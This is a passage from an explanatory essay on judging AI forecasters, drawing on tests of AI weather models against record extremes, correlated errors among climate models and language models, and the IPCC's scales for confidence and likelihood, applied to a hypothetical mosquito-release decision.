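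These tests have limits. Outside the game, the researchers set reasoning models to minimal reasoning, which might have hurt the stronger ones' performance. But in the game, the reversal was larger among models using their default reasoning (−0.56). The most capable model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may behave differently. The models also worked alone with only the information in the prompt, whereas an AI forecaster searches for evidence and combines several runs. The study is a good reason to test AI forecasters at long horizons, but it doesn't establish that today's systems would fail.

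### AI weather models and unprecedented extremes

Weather models allow a more direct test, because researchers can remove extremes from the training data and see whether a model can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested FourCastNet, an AI weather model, this way. They removed nearly every sample containing a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above from its 1979–2015 training data, then tested the model on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

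A version trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, as did one with the same amount of data removed at random, but the version trained without strong cyclones failed. When a storm was already stronger than any in its training data, this version forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

Average scores would not have identified the version that failed, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones. A check for physical consistency would not have helped either, because the winds and pressures in the failed forecasts were no less consistent with physics than those in the successful ones.

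Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model with strong storms removed from the data for only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some success with Category 5 cyclones in that region, apparently because they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures did not help, since different physical processes drive them. Whether a past event is a useful guide seems to depend more on how it works than on its size. For the mosquito release, the closest past cases may be invasive species and insecticide campaigns, but they may be no more useful than the non-tropical storms were.

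Sun and colleagues studied one model and one kind of event. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, covered far more cases. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting a record each time the temperature or wind at a location was more extreme than any value there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017.

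Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The AI models were mostly more accurate on ordinary weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at nearly all forecast horizons. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

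Part of the gap arises because each of these models gives a single forecast and is trained to minimize squared error, so it learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 36°C, the average is 37.8°C. A model that forecasts 37.8°C gives no warning that a 40°C record might be broken, even if its average is based on the correct probabilities. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 42°C.

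A test that covers only places where a record was broken doesn't count false alarms, so it favours models that predict too many records. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and ran further checks, which also favoured HRES.

Zhang then worked with another group on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which applied several scores to the same forecasts for 2022. HRES again did best when only actual records counted. The AI models did better at longer horizons on a score that includes false alarms, though this score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. For heat records, the models made very different errors:

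| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted them. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might prefer HRES, which predicts extremes more readily, while one facing a costly evacuation might prefer Aurora. An earlier comparison, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), used the same statistical method to convert every model's single forecasts into probabilities, and found that AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

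### What the ensemble tests settled

An ensemble avoids the averaging problem because some of its forecasts can show a record even when their average does not. In October 2026, three papers compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026).

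| | Wessel and colleagues | Van Velthoven and colleagues | Chalumeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ensembles | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Events | Heat on land | Heat, cold and wind on land | 178 tropical cyclones |
| Period | 2022 | 2022 | 2021–2023 and 2025 |
| Horizon | Up to 5 days | 2 to 10 days | Up to 15 days |

Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind model, the figure was 9–17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still had better overall scores.

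These results depend on which temperature estimates are treated as the truth. Most places have no thermometer, so weather centres estimate the temperature there by combining observations with a model. Two widely used sets of estimates contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against the set used to fine-tune them, but the results were mixed with the other set. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10–19% better than the physics-based ensemble's. This is stronger evidence, although both sets of estimates also draw on station data.

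Van Velthoven and colleagues compared forecasts of weather further beyond the old records. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores for heat were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the record itself, and 55–62% better at a threshold far beyond it. Most of the advantage at the higher threshold came from avoiding false alarms, because only 28 cases passed it and the physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often. The wider gap therefore doesn't establish that AI's advantage grows as the weather becomes more extreme. For cold, however, the AI ensembles forecast the most extreme observed records better than the physics-based ensemble did. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

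Cyclone forecasts show similarly mixed results. In 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast storm locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that Chalumeau and colleagues could compare, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

The three papers are less independent than they look, because all of them tested WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, both Google DeepMind models, and two covered the same year. Even so, their results make it hard to argue that AI models in general cannot forecast temperatures above local records.

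None of these ensemble tests repeated the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which the model's training data contained no comparable event in the tropics. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on global weather has learned from both. Nobody has shown that these ensembles can forecast an event unlike anything in their training data. Physics World reports that the researchers who ran the original test on record-breaking events are now examining probabilistic models too.

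### Two hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. A hurricane researcher interviewed in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) said that by the end of that year's Atlantic season, the model was already among the best at predicting both a storm's path and its strength.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Google DeepMind's model had so far predicted storm tracks more accurately that year than any other public model, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, and had also outperformed the official forecasts. A month later, Hurricane Isaias hit Florida near Destin. Conventional models had at first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

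This record is impressive, and leaked answers can't explain it. But it mostly covers storm tracks, and Sun and colleagues point out that large-scale winds, which are not rare, largely determine where a cyclone goes. Their failed model predicted tracks about as well as the version trained on all the data. Isaias made landfall as a Category 2 storm, well within the range of past hurricanes, and it was the first Atlantic hurricane of the season.

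The hurricane record also belongs only to Google DeepMind's model. Lowry (2026) makes this point about competing AI models in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. A government could not use that record to justify trusting another company's weather model, let alone a language model's forecast about mosquitoes.

### Climate emulators outside their training range

Users of a climate emulator may have to wait decades to learn whether an extrapolation worked, so developers look for conditions that differ from the training data but for which an answer already exists.

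The seasons provide one test, because outside the tropics the difference between January and July is usually much larger than the warming expected this century. Developers can train an emulator on part of the year and check how it responds in the rest. But sunlight drives the seasons, whereas greenhouse gases trap heat all year round and the deep ocean takes centuries to adjust. An emulator that has correctly learned the effect of sunlight could therefore still get the effect of carbon dioxide wrong.

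Ancient climates come closer in this respect, because carbon dioxide levels were different. At the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, they were roughly a third lower than just before industrialisation. But evidence from ice cores and sediments is sparse, and vast ice sheets also affected the climate. An emulator that predicts a colder climate well may not predict a hotter one well. Warm periods millions of years ago are more relevant, but the evidence about them is even weaker.

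Developers can also run a physics-based climate model under several emissions scenarios, train the emulator on some of them and test it on the rest. If they hold back a middle scenario, the emulator only has to fill a gap between cases it has seen, whereas holding back the highest one forces it to extrapolate. Either way, the test can't reveal biases that the emulator has copied from the climate model.

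Choosing test cases at random is worse than withholding all the most extreme ones, because similar extremes end up in both the training data and the test. For this reason, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) set a boundary based on how long storms lasted and how intense they became, and withheld all 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey, from its rainfall model's training data.

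Emulators are appealing partly because they are fast enough to simulate thousands of years of weather, which lets researchers count very rare events. But if an emulator cannot produce storms stronger than those it learned from, the extra years will add little information about the worst storms, however precise the resulting estimate looks. Sun and colleagues suggest testing for this by running a physics-based model for hundreds of years, training the emulator on a short stretch of that run, and checking whether it reproduces the frequency of extremes in the whole run.

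An emulator that passes several of these tests deserves more trust than one that passes one of them many times, because each substitute differs from future warming in its own way.

### When AI progress broke its trend

Forecasts can also fail because the field changes. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve one of them that year. An AI-assisted proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared that November.

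By historical standards, 5% was not obviously too low, since mathematicians solved only one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, between 2000 and 2025. But people did nearly all the work in that period, so the historical rate was a poor guide by 2026.

One miss does not show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 5% chance should sometimes happen. People also remember this forecast because it failed. Judging forecasters only by such cases repeats the mistake of scoring weather models only where records were broken. A fair test would cover every forecast about AI progress from that summer, including those about breakthroughs that never came.

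The miss should still change an observer's mind, but how much depends on their prior beliefs. Suppose an observer thought there was an 80% chance that the forecasters' 5% was right, and a 20% chance that the forecasters were lagging behind the field and the true figure was 40%. After the proof, the probability that the forecasters were lagging rises to 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 67%. If the observer had initially thought there was only a 2% chance that they were lagging, it rises to about 14%.

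Long-range forecasts can err in either direction. In the study by Merrill and colleagues, the more capable models expected growth to continue, but it stopped. In this case, forecasters expected too little progress. An institution therefore can't protect itself by always adjusting long-range forecasts in the same direction. If the AI forecaster based its 0.5% on the harm done by earlier species introductions, the true risk could be higher or lower, depending on how a self-spreading genetic change differs from those introductions.

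## Agreement and disagreement between models

The governments could ask several AI forecasters the mosquito question and see whether the answers agree. Alexander checked the forecast for colds this way, and the check can be done before the outcome is known. Its value depends on whether the forecasters were likely to make different mistakes. Weather and climate scientists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they seldom rely on one run of one model.

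### Three kinds of ensemble

An ensemble can vary the starting point, the settings or the model itself. Its spread reflects only the uncertainty about whatever it varies.

Nobody can measure the wind and temperature everywhere, so weather services run one model from many slightly different starting states of the atmosphere, all compatible with the measurements. The small differences grow, and a week or two into the forecast, some runs may show a storm that others don't.

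Over decades, model runs with different starting points produce different natural swings, such as warm and cool phases of the Pacific. For example, *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compared climate models with satellite measurements of Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the solar energy the planet absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. The measured imbalance reached a record 1.8 watts per square metre in 2023. Myhre and colleagues (2025) found that no model reached this value, but they used only one run of each. Bimpiri and colleagues used 239 runs of 30 models, and the record fell within the range of those runs.

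The second kind of ensemble varies a model's settings. Climate models can't simulate every cloud, so they use simplified formulas containing numbers such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. Several values of each number may fit the evidence. Running the model with many combinations of these values shows how much the forecast depends on them, but every run still uses the same formulas.

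Scientists sample structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a model has the right form, by comparing models that different groups have built. This is the most demanding of the three comparisons, but it is still incomplete because a process that no group has thought of will be missing from every model.

AI forecasters have rough equivalents of all three kinds of variation. Running one system ten times shows how much its answer depends on chance. Changing the prompt or the number of searches varies the settings. Asking a system built on another company's language model varies the model. Alur and colleagues average several runs, which removes much of the variation due to chance, but an error in what the language model has learned about mosquitoes would affect every run, so fifty runs could agree closely on a wrong number.

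### When spread predicts error

Weather services can test whether an ensemble's spread is a good guide to its error. Each day they record the spread of the forecasts and, once the weather has happened, the error of their average. They then group the days by spread. If the ensemble is reliable, days with twice the spread have errors that are typically about twice as large. Over many days, a reliable ensemble of n forecasts should satisfy

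average squared error = (1 + 1/n) × average variance of the forecasts

For 51 forecasts, the correction for n is only 2%. A single day is weak evidence because the average of a widely spread ensemble can be right by luck, but a weather service can check thousands of days and places.

Another test is to record where the outcome falls among the forecasts. If a service sorts 51 forecasts from lowest to highest, there are 52 slots where the outcome can fall, including one below the lowest forecast and one above the highest. The outcome should land in each slot equally often, so it should fall outside the ensemble 2 times in 52, or about 4% of the time. If it falls outside 15% of the time, the ensemble is too narrow and the service can widen it.

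Nobody can do this for the climate of 2100, because there will be only one outcome and it depends on emissions that people have yet to choose. The available models are also not a random sample of possible models, because research centres contribute whichever ones they have built. Their developers knew how much the world had warmed, so a match with past warming is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

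Bimpiri and colleagues ran a limited test over a shorter period. They plotted each run's energy imbalance in 2001–2012 against its warming from that period to 2013–2024. The line through all the runs correctly gave the observed warming. But among individual runs with a realistic imbalance, one cooled and another warmed more than twice as fast as the real world. Bimpiri and colleagues attribute the line's success to natural variability, which affects the climate of 2100 much less than that of the next twelve years.

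When questions settle quickly, developers of AI forecasters can check, as weather services can, whether errors are larger on questions where systems disagree. For the mosquito release, they would have to assume that any relationship they found in forecasts of elections and share prices also holds in ecology.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that n forecasts have errors with the same variance, σ², and that the errors of every pair have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has the variance

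σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be σ²/n. The n correlated forecasts are therefore worth the same as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of models is 20/12.4, or about 1.6.

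| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasts | 20 forecasts | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand forecasts are worth less than two independent ones.

Correlated errors also make the spread too small. A shared error moves all the forecasts together, so the variance among them is on average only σ²(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.6, the spread reflects only 40% of the error variance. A constant bias shared by all the forecasts is worse, because it adds nothing to the spread and averaging can't remove it.

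Climate models have correlated errors partly because they share code. The British model UKESM1, for example, is built around another British model, HadGEM3. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) lists how much each model warms if carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year until it has doubled. UKESM1 warms by 2.79°C and HadGEM3 by 2.55°C, both near the top of the list. Because the two models share much of their code, their agreement is weaker evidence for rapid warming than agreement between two independent models would be.

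Models that share code can still give different results. The Norwegian model NorESM2 took much of its code from the American CESM2, but one version warms by 1.33°C, compared with 2.06°C for CESM2. A few changed components can outweigh all the shared ones, so a family tree of models is an imperfect guide to which errors they share.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies train their language models on much of the same public text, and AI forecasters that search the web may retrieve the same pages. On ForecastBench, many also receive the same market price. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

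*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten answers to choose from, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company had more similar errors. Accurate models also had more similar errors than less accurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

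Later tests on other tasks found the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined language models that judge other models' answers. Three leading judges from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which one.

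These tests had answer keys, whereas a forecast is about something nobody knows yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how correlated models' errors were on actual forecasting questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 settled Metaculus questions, using only the question and its background text. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites earlier research that puts the correlation between people in a crowd at 0.1–0.3.

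The correlation of 0.77 overstates how often the models made the same mistake, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. Suppose two forecasters both give 50% to a series of events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Their errors are identical every time, so the correlation is 1, although neither has made a mistake. Still, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions and the best of the three models scored 0.161, which suggests that much of the models' error was avoidable. The models were also old by the standards of late 2026.

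All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation between their errors does not reflect this shared bias, because it measures each error relative to that model's own average error.

Human forecasters may add more independent judgement if they haven't already consulted the same AI systems. Spiro looked for signs of AI influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than new evidence could explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and far more people use AI now.

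Agreement can still be useful evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models can identify correct reasoning better than models trained to check each step. This works better when the models' errors are less correlated, and it cannot detect an error when every model gives the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 test questions, and on seven of these at least 36 models chose the same answer. Some of the answers that nearly all the models chose were marked wrong only because the test was flawed.

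### Choosing the best or averaging them all

If many models share their errors, an institution might do better to use a few carefully chosen ones. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the trade-off with an identity that holds exactly for squared errors:

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasters − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between each forecast and their mean. Suppose two forecasters give 60% and 80% to an event that happens. Their average squared error is 0.10 and the diversity is 0.01, so their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. If a third forecaster gives 20%, the diversity rises to 0.06, but the average squared error rises to 0.28, and the new average forecast of 53% has a squared error of 0.22. Adding a forecaster who disagrees with the others reduces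 the error of the average forecast only if that forecaster is accurate enough.

Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, compared ways of combining forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. Each combination used five forecasts per question, and they tried all 101 allowed ways of dividing these among the models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same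 questions and gave no margins of error.

In FutureEval's summer 2026 round, the bots did worse against the professionals when nobody selected the best ones. The ten best bots scored −0.26, as reported above, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, according to Wilson. On a yes-or-no question, that gap is like giving a probability of 53% instead of 60% to something that happens.

In the spring round, Metaculus reported that the best bot alone scored −4.51 and that teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores worsened beyond ten bots and levelled off at about 50. With 99 questions, the differences between teams of ten or fewer are too small to show which size is best. The identity doesn't hold exactly, because Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, but many weak bots can move a median too. Metaculus itself ran more than a third of the 173 bots in the spring and gave its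 bots nearly identical prompts. The full team therefore included many copies of one method, much as a climate ensemble may include several versions of one model.

To avoid rewarding luck, Metaculus chose the bot team using questions that only the bots had answered, then compared it with the professionals on different questions. An institution picking forecasters should also select them on one set of questions and test them on another.

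Combining two weaker forecasters may sometimes work as well as using the single best one. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on ForecastBench in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They split 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and used separate data to learn how much weight to give each member of a pair. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs, so luck may have helped some of the successful ones. Adding more models did not consistently improve the results.

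The evidence favours a small team of accurate forecasters who make different errors. To choose the team, an institution needs past questions similar to the new one. Bots that did well on one set of FutureEval questions also did well on another set from the same tournament, but the governments have no settled questions about self-spreading genetic changes. Climate scientists faced a similar problem when some of their models began to project much faster warming than the rest.

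### The climate models that ran hot

A climate model's equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming it projects if carbon dioxide doubles and then stays at that level. About a fifth of the newest generation of models had very high sensitivities, around 5°C or more, largely because of changes in how they simulated clouds. Boardman and colleagues note that sensitivity varied more among the new models than among the previous generation.

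Earlier IPCC reports had usually weighted every model equally in their projections of warming. If that had continued, the hot models would have raised the average. For example, if four-fifths of the models average 3.2°C and the rest average 5.5°C, the overall average is about 3.7°C.

In 2021 the IPCC instead estimated climate sensitivity by combining evidence from the physics of clouds and other processes, warming since the 19th century, ancient climates, and relationships between models' simulations of the past and the future. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a very likely range (at least a 90% chance) of 2–5°C. It also used past warming to adjust its projections of future temperature, rather than giving every model equal weight.

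Boardman and colleagues compare climate models with past warming using the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. It is lower than the equilibrium sensitivity because the deep ocean has not yet fully warmed. Models that warmed more in recent decades tend to have a higher transient response, a relationship climate scientists call an emergent constraint. For example, UKESM1 warmed by 1.44°C between 1975 and 2024 and has a response of 2.79°C, while the Japanese model MIROC6 warmed by 0.54°C and has a response of 1.55°C. The researchers fit a line through all the models and find the point on it that matches measured warming.

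With data up to 2024, this method gives a transient response of 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28–2.33°C. The record temperatures of 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate only slightly. Projections adjusted this way fall in the low to middle part of the models' range, and Boardman and colleagues conclude that keeping warming below 2°C is still feasible.

### What the energy imbalance added

Temperature is only one record of the climate's response. Energy imbalance is another, and it has grown faster than most models simulate. A simple equation connects it to sensitivity:

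N = F + λΔT + ε

N is the imbalance, F is the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other influences, ΔT is the warming so far, and ε is natural variability. λ is negative because a warmer planet loses more heat. Warming stops when N returns to zero, so without natural variability the eventual warming is −F/λ. If doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, a λ of −1.3 gives 3°C of eventual warming and a λ of −0.8 gives 4.9°C.

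In a model with low sensitivity, λ is strongly negative, so warming quickly offsets the heating and limits how much the imbalance can grow. Myhre and colleagues argued in 2025 that such models can't reproduce the measured trend in the sunlight Earth absorbs. Their finding counts against the models that the temperature record had favoured.

There is also a reason to distrust the temperature record. Between 1980 and 2005, the eastern Pacific warmed slowly or cooled. Bimpiri and colleagues explain that this came with more low cloud, which reflected sunlight and kept the energy imbalance smaller. The region has warmed more recently. Some climate scientists therefore argue that constraints based on temperature are biased low, because they treat a temporary pattern as the climate's lasting response.

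Bimpiri and colleagues agree that most models underestimate the trend in the imbalance, but they doubt that low sensitivity is the main cause. Only 10 of 30 models matched the trend for 2001–2025, and two simulated a falling imbalance. The models' imbalance was too large at the start of the satellite record and too small at the end, which Bimpiri and colleagues think points to natural variability or to errors in the heating effects that modellers supplied. For example, air pollution that cools the planet has declined faster than the models assumed. The average size of the imbalance best fits models with sensitivities of 3–5°C.

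That disagrees less than it seems to with the paper by Boardman and colleagues, published in the same journal six days earlier. Bimpiri and colleagues also use a two-layer climate model, in which a sensitivity of 3°C corresponds to a transient response of about 1.8°C. By that conversion, Boardman and colleagues' central estimate of 1.81°C for the transient response implies a sensitivity of about 3°C, the lower end of the 3–5°C range. The temperature evidence is more compatible with sensitivities below 3°C, and the imbalance evidence with those above it.

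Weighting models by their fit to one record would have favoured different models depending on the record. A good fit can also be an accident. The South Korean model KACE came very close to the measured trend in the imbalance, but it had almost no trend before 2014 or after 2015, only an upward jump where the simulation of the past joined the simulation of the future. The jump may have occurred because the future simulation left out the small amount of volcanic dust that modellers had agreed to include. CESM2 apparently did include it, and its imbalance dropped at the join. Without that drop, CESM2's trend would have been about twice as large and closer to the measurements. A formula that rewarded fit to the trend would have favoured KACE over CESM2 because of these changes at the join.

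Weighting models by performance can still be better than counting them equally. It is safer when the same models fit several records with different weaknesses, and when the modellers can explain why a good fit to each record should mean a good forecast. Similarly, before giving one AI forecaster most of the weight, evaluators would check its accuracy on several kinds of relevant questions, such as those about invasive species, insecticide campaigns and the spread of genes in the wild.

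### Three forecasts of the mosquito release

Suppose the governments ask two more AI forecasters about the release. The original system gave 0.5%, and the new ones give 1.5% and 5%.

The spread shows that the 0.5% forecast depends on which system the governments asked. This matters if they would accept a 1% risk but not a 5% risk, because the choice of forecaster would determine the decision. If they would accept a 10% risk, all three forecasts support the release, though all three could still be too low.

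Combining the forecasts also requires choosing a method. The median is 1.5%, the ordinary average is 2.3%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.6%. The 5% forecast makes up most of the ordinary average, but replacing it with any other number above 1.5% wouldn't change the median. Past tests are little help in choosing between these methods. Aitchison and colleagues limited every combined forecast to between 5% and 95%, so 0.5%, 1.5% and 5% would all have counted as 5% in their test.

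The forecasts range from 0.5% to 5%, but this does not mean that the true risk probably lies in that range. If the three errors were independent on the log-odds scale, an interval of one standard error either side of the average would run from about 0.8% to 3%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the interval would be about 0.3% to 7%, wider than the range of the forecasts. Both calculations assume that the systems share no constant bias, and both are rough because there are only three forecasts. If all three systems overlooked the same way for the release to cause harm, the true risk could be higher than any of these numbers.

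If all three systems had given 0.5%, their agreement would have been less reassuring than it looked. A minister could have told the public that three independent systems had reached the same conclusion. But at a correlation of 0.6, the three forecasts would have provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and less if all three systems had relied on the same review of earlier species introductions.

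Some of the disagreement may come from the correction that moves raw forecasts away from 50%, rather than from how the systems read the evidence about mosquitoes. If all three had started from a raw forecast of 6.6% and raised the odds to different powers (2 for the first system, about 1.6 for the second and about 1.1 for the third), they would have produced almost exactly the forecasts they gave. The governments should therefore ask for the raw forecasts as well as the final ones.

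They should also find out why one system gave 5%. It may have found evidence, missed by the others, that the genetic change could pass to a related mosquito species. In that case, taking the median would discard the most important fact any of them found. Or it may have counted a temporary fall in the number of insect-eating birds as severe, lasting harm, in which case it answered a different question.

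## How the IPCC separates confidence from probability

A forecast of 0.5% doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An AI forecaster could arrive at that number from hundreds of similar releases or from a loose analogy with one invasive species. The IPCC addresses this problem with two scales, one for the chance of an outcome and one for the strength of the support for a finding.

For years the IPCC's three working groups, which cover physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it, used these scales differently. After an outside review criticised this in 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out one approach for all three.

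### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research lead to the same conclusion. Authors then rate agreement across the scientific field, not just within the author team, as low, medium or high. Consistent evidence doesn't guarantee high agreement, because ten weak studies can all find the same thing without persuading many scientists.

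Authors combine the two ratings, without a formula, into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give either a confidence level or a probability. When only one rating is at the top of its scale, they give one of these if they can. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to present findings of low or very low confidence only for areas of major concern, and to explain why they included them.

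Two forecasts can give the same probability but deserve different levels of confidence. Suppose one forecaster knows of 1,000 comparable releases, five of which caused severe harm, and so puts the risk at 0.5%. Another knows of none and also says 0.5%, based on general reasoning that it gives the same weight as ten cases (0.05 of them harmful). If the next release causes severe harm, the first forecast rises to 6/1,001, or 0.6%, and the second to 1.05/11, or 9.5%. The second changes far more because it rested on less evidence, so only the first forecaster had much reason to be confident in its original estimate.

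### The likelihood scale

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Their boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy. Authors who have enough information for a narrower range or a full probability distribution should give that instead of a term from the table.

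Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not", which means a probability of 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. Someone who has no idea whether a species will survive has no grounds for giving that range and should report that the evidence is limited. An AI forecaster that has to return a single probability can't express this distinction. It may answer 50% because it found strong evidence on both sides or because it found nothing.

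### How precise a statement the evidence allows

Six criteria, labelled A to F, link what authors know about a quantity to what they may report.

| | What authors know | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or they understand the processes behind it poorly | Evidence and agreement only |
| B | The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
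| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | That probability |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles |

Under E and F, confidence should be high or very high, and authors can leave it unstated. If an IPCC report says "very likely" without giving a confidence level, it therefore normally implies high confidence. Some of the note's authors later allowed exceptions, as long as the report gives the lower confidence level next to the probability.

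This rule is demanding because almost any model can produce a probability. If 40 of 50 climate model runs show a region drying, that gives 80%, but authors who suspect that all the runs share an error should not report 80% as the chance of drying. They may be able to say only, with medium confidence, that drying is the more plausible direction.

### Explaining a judgement

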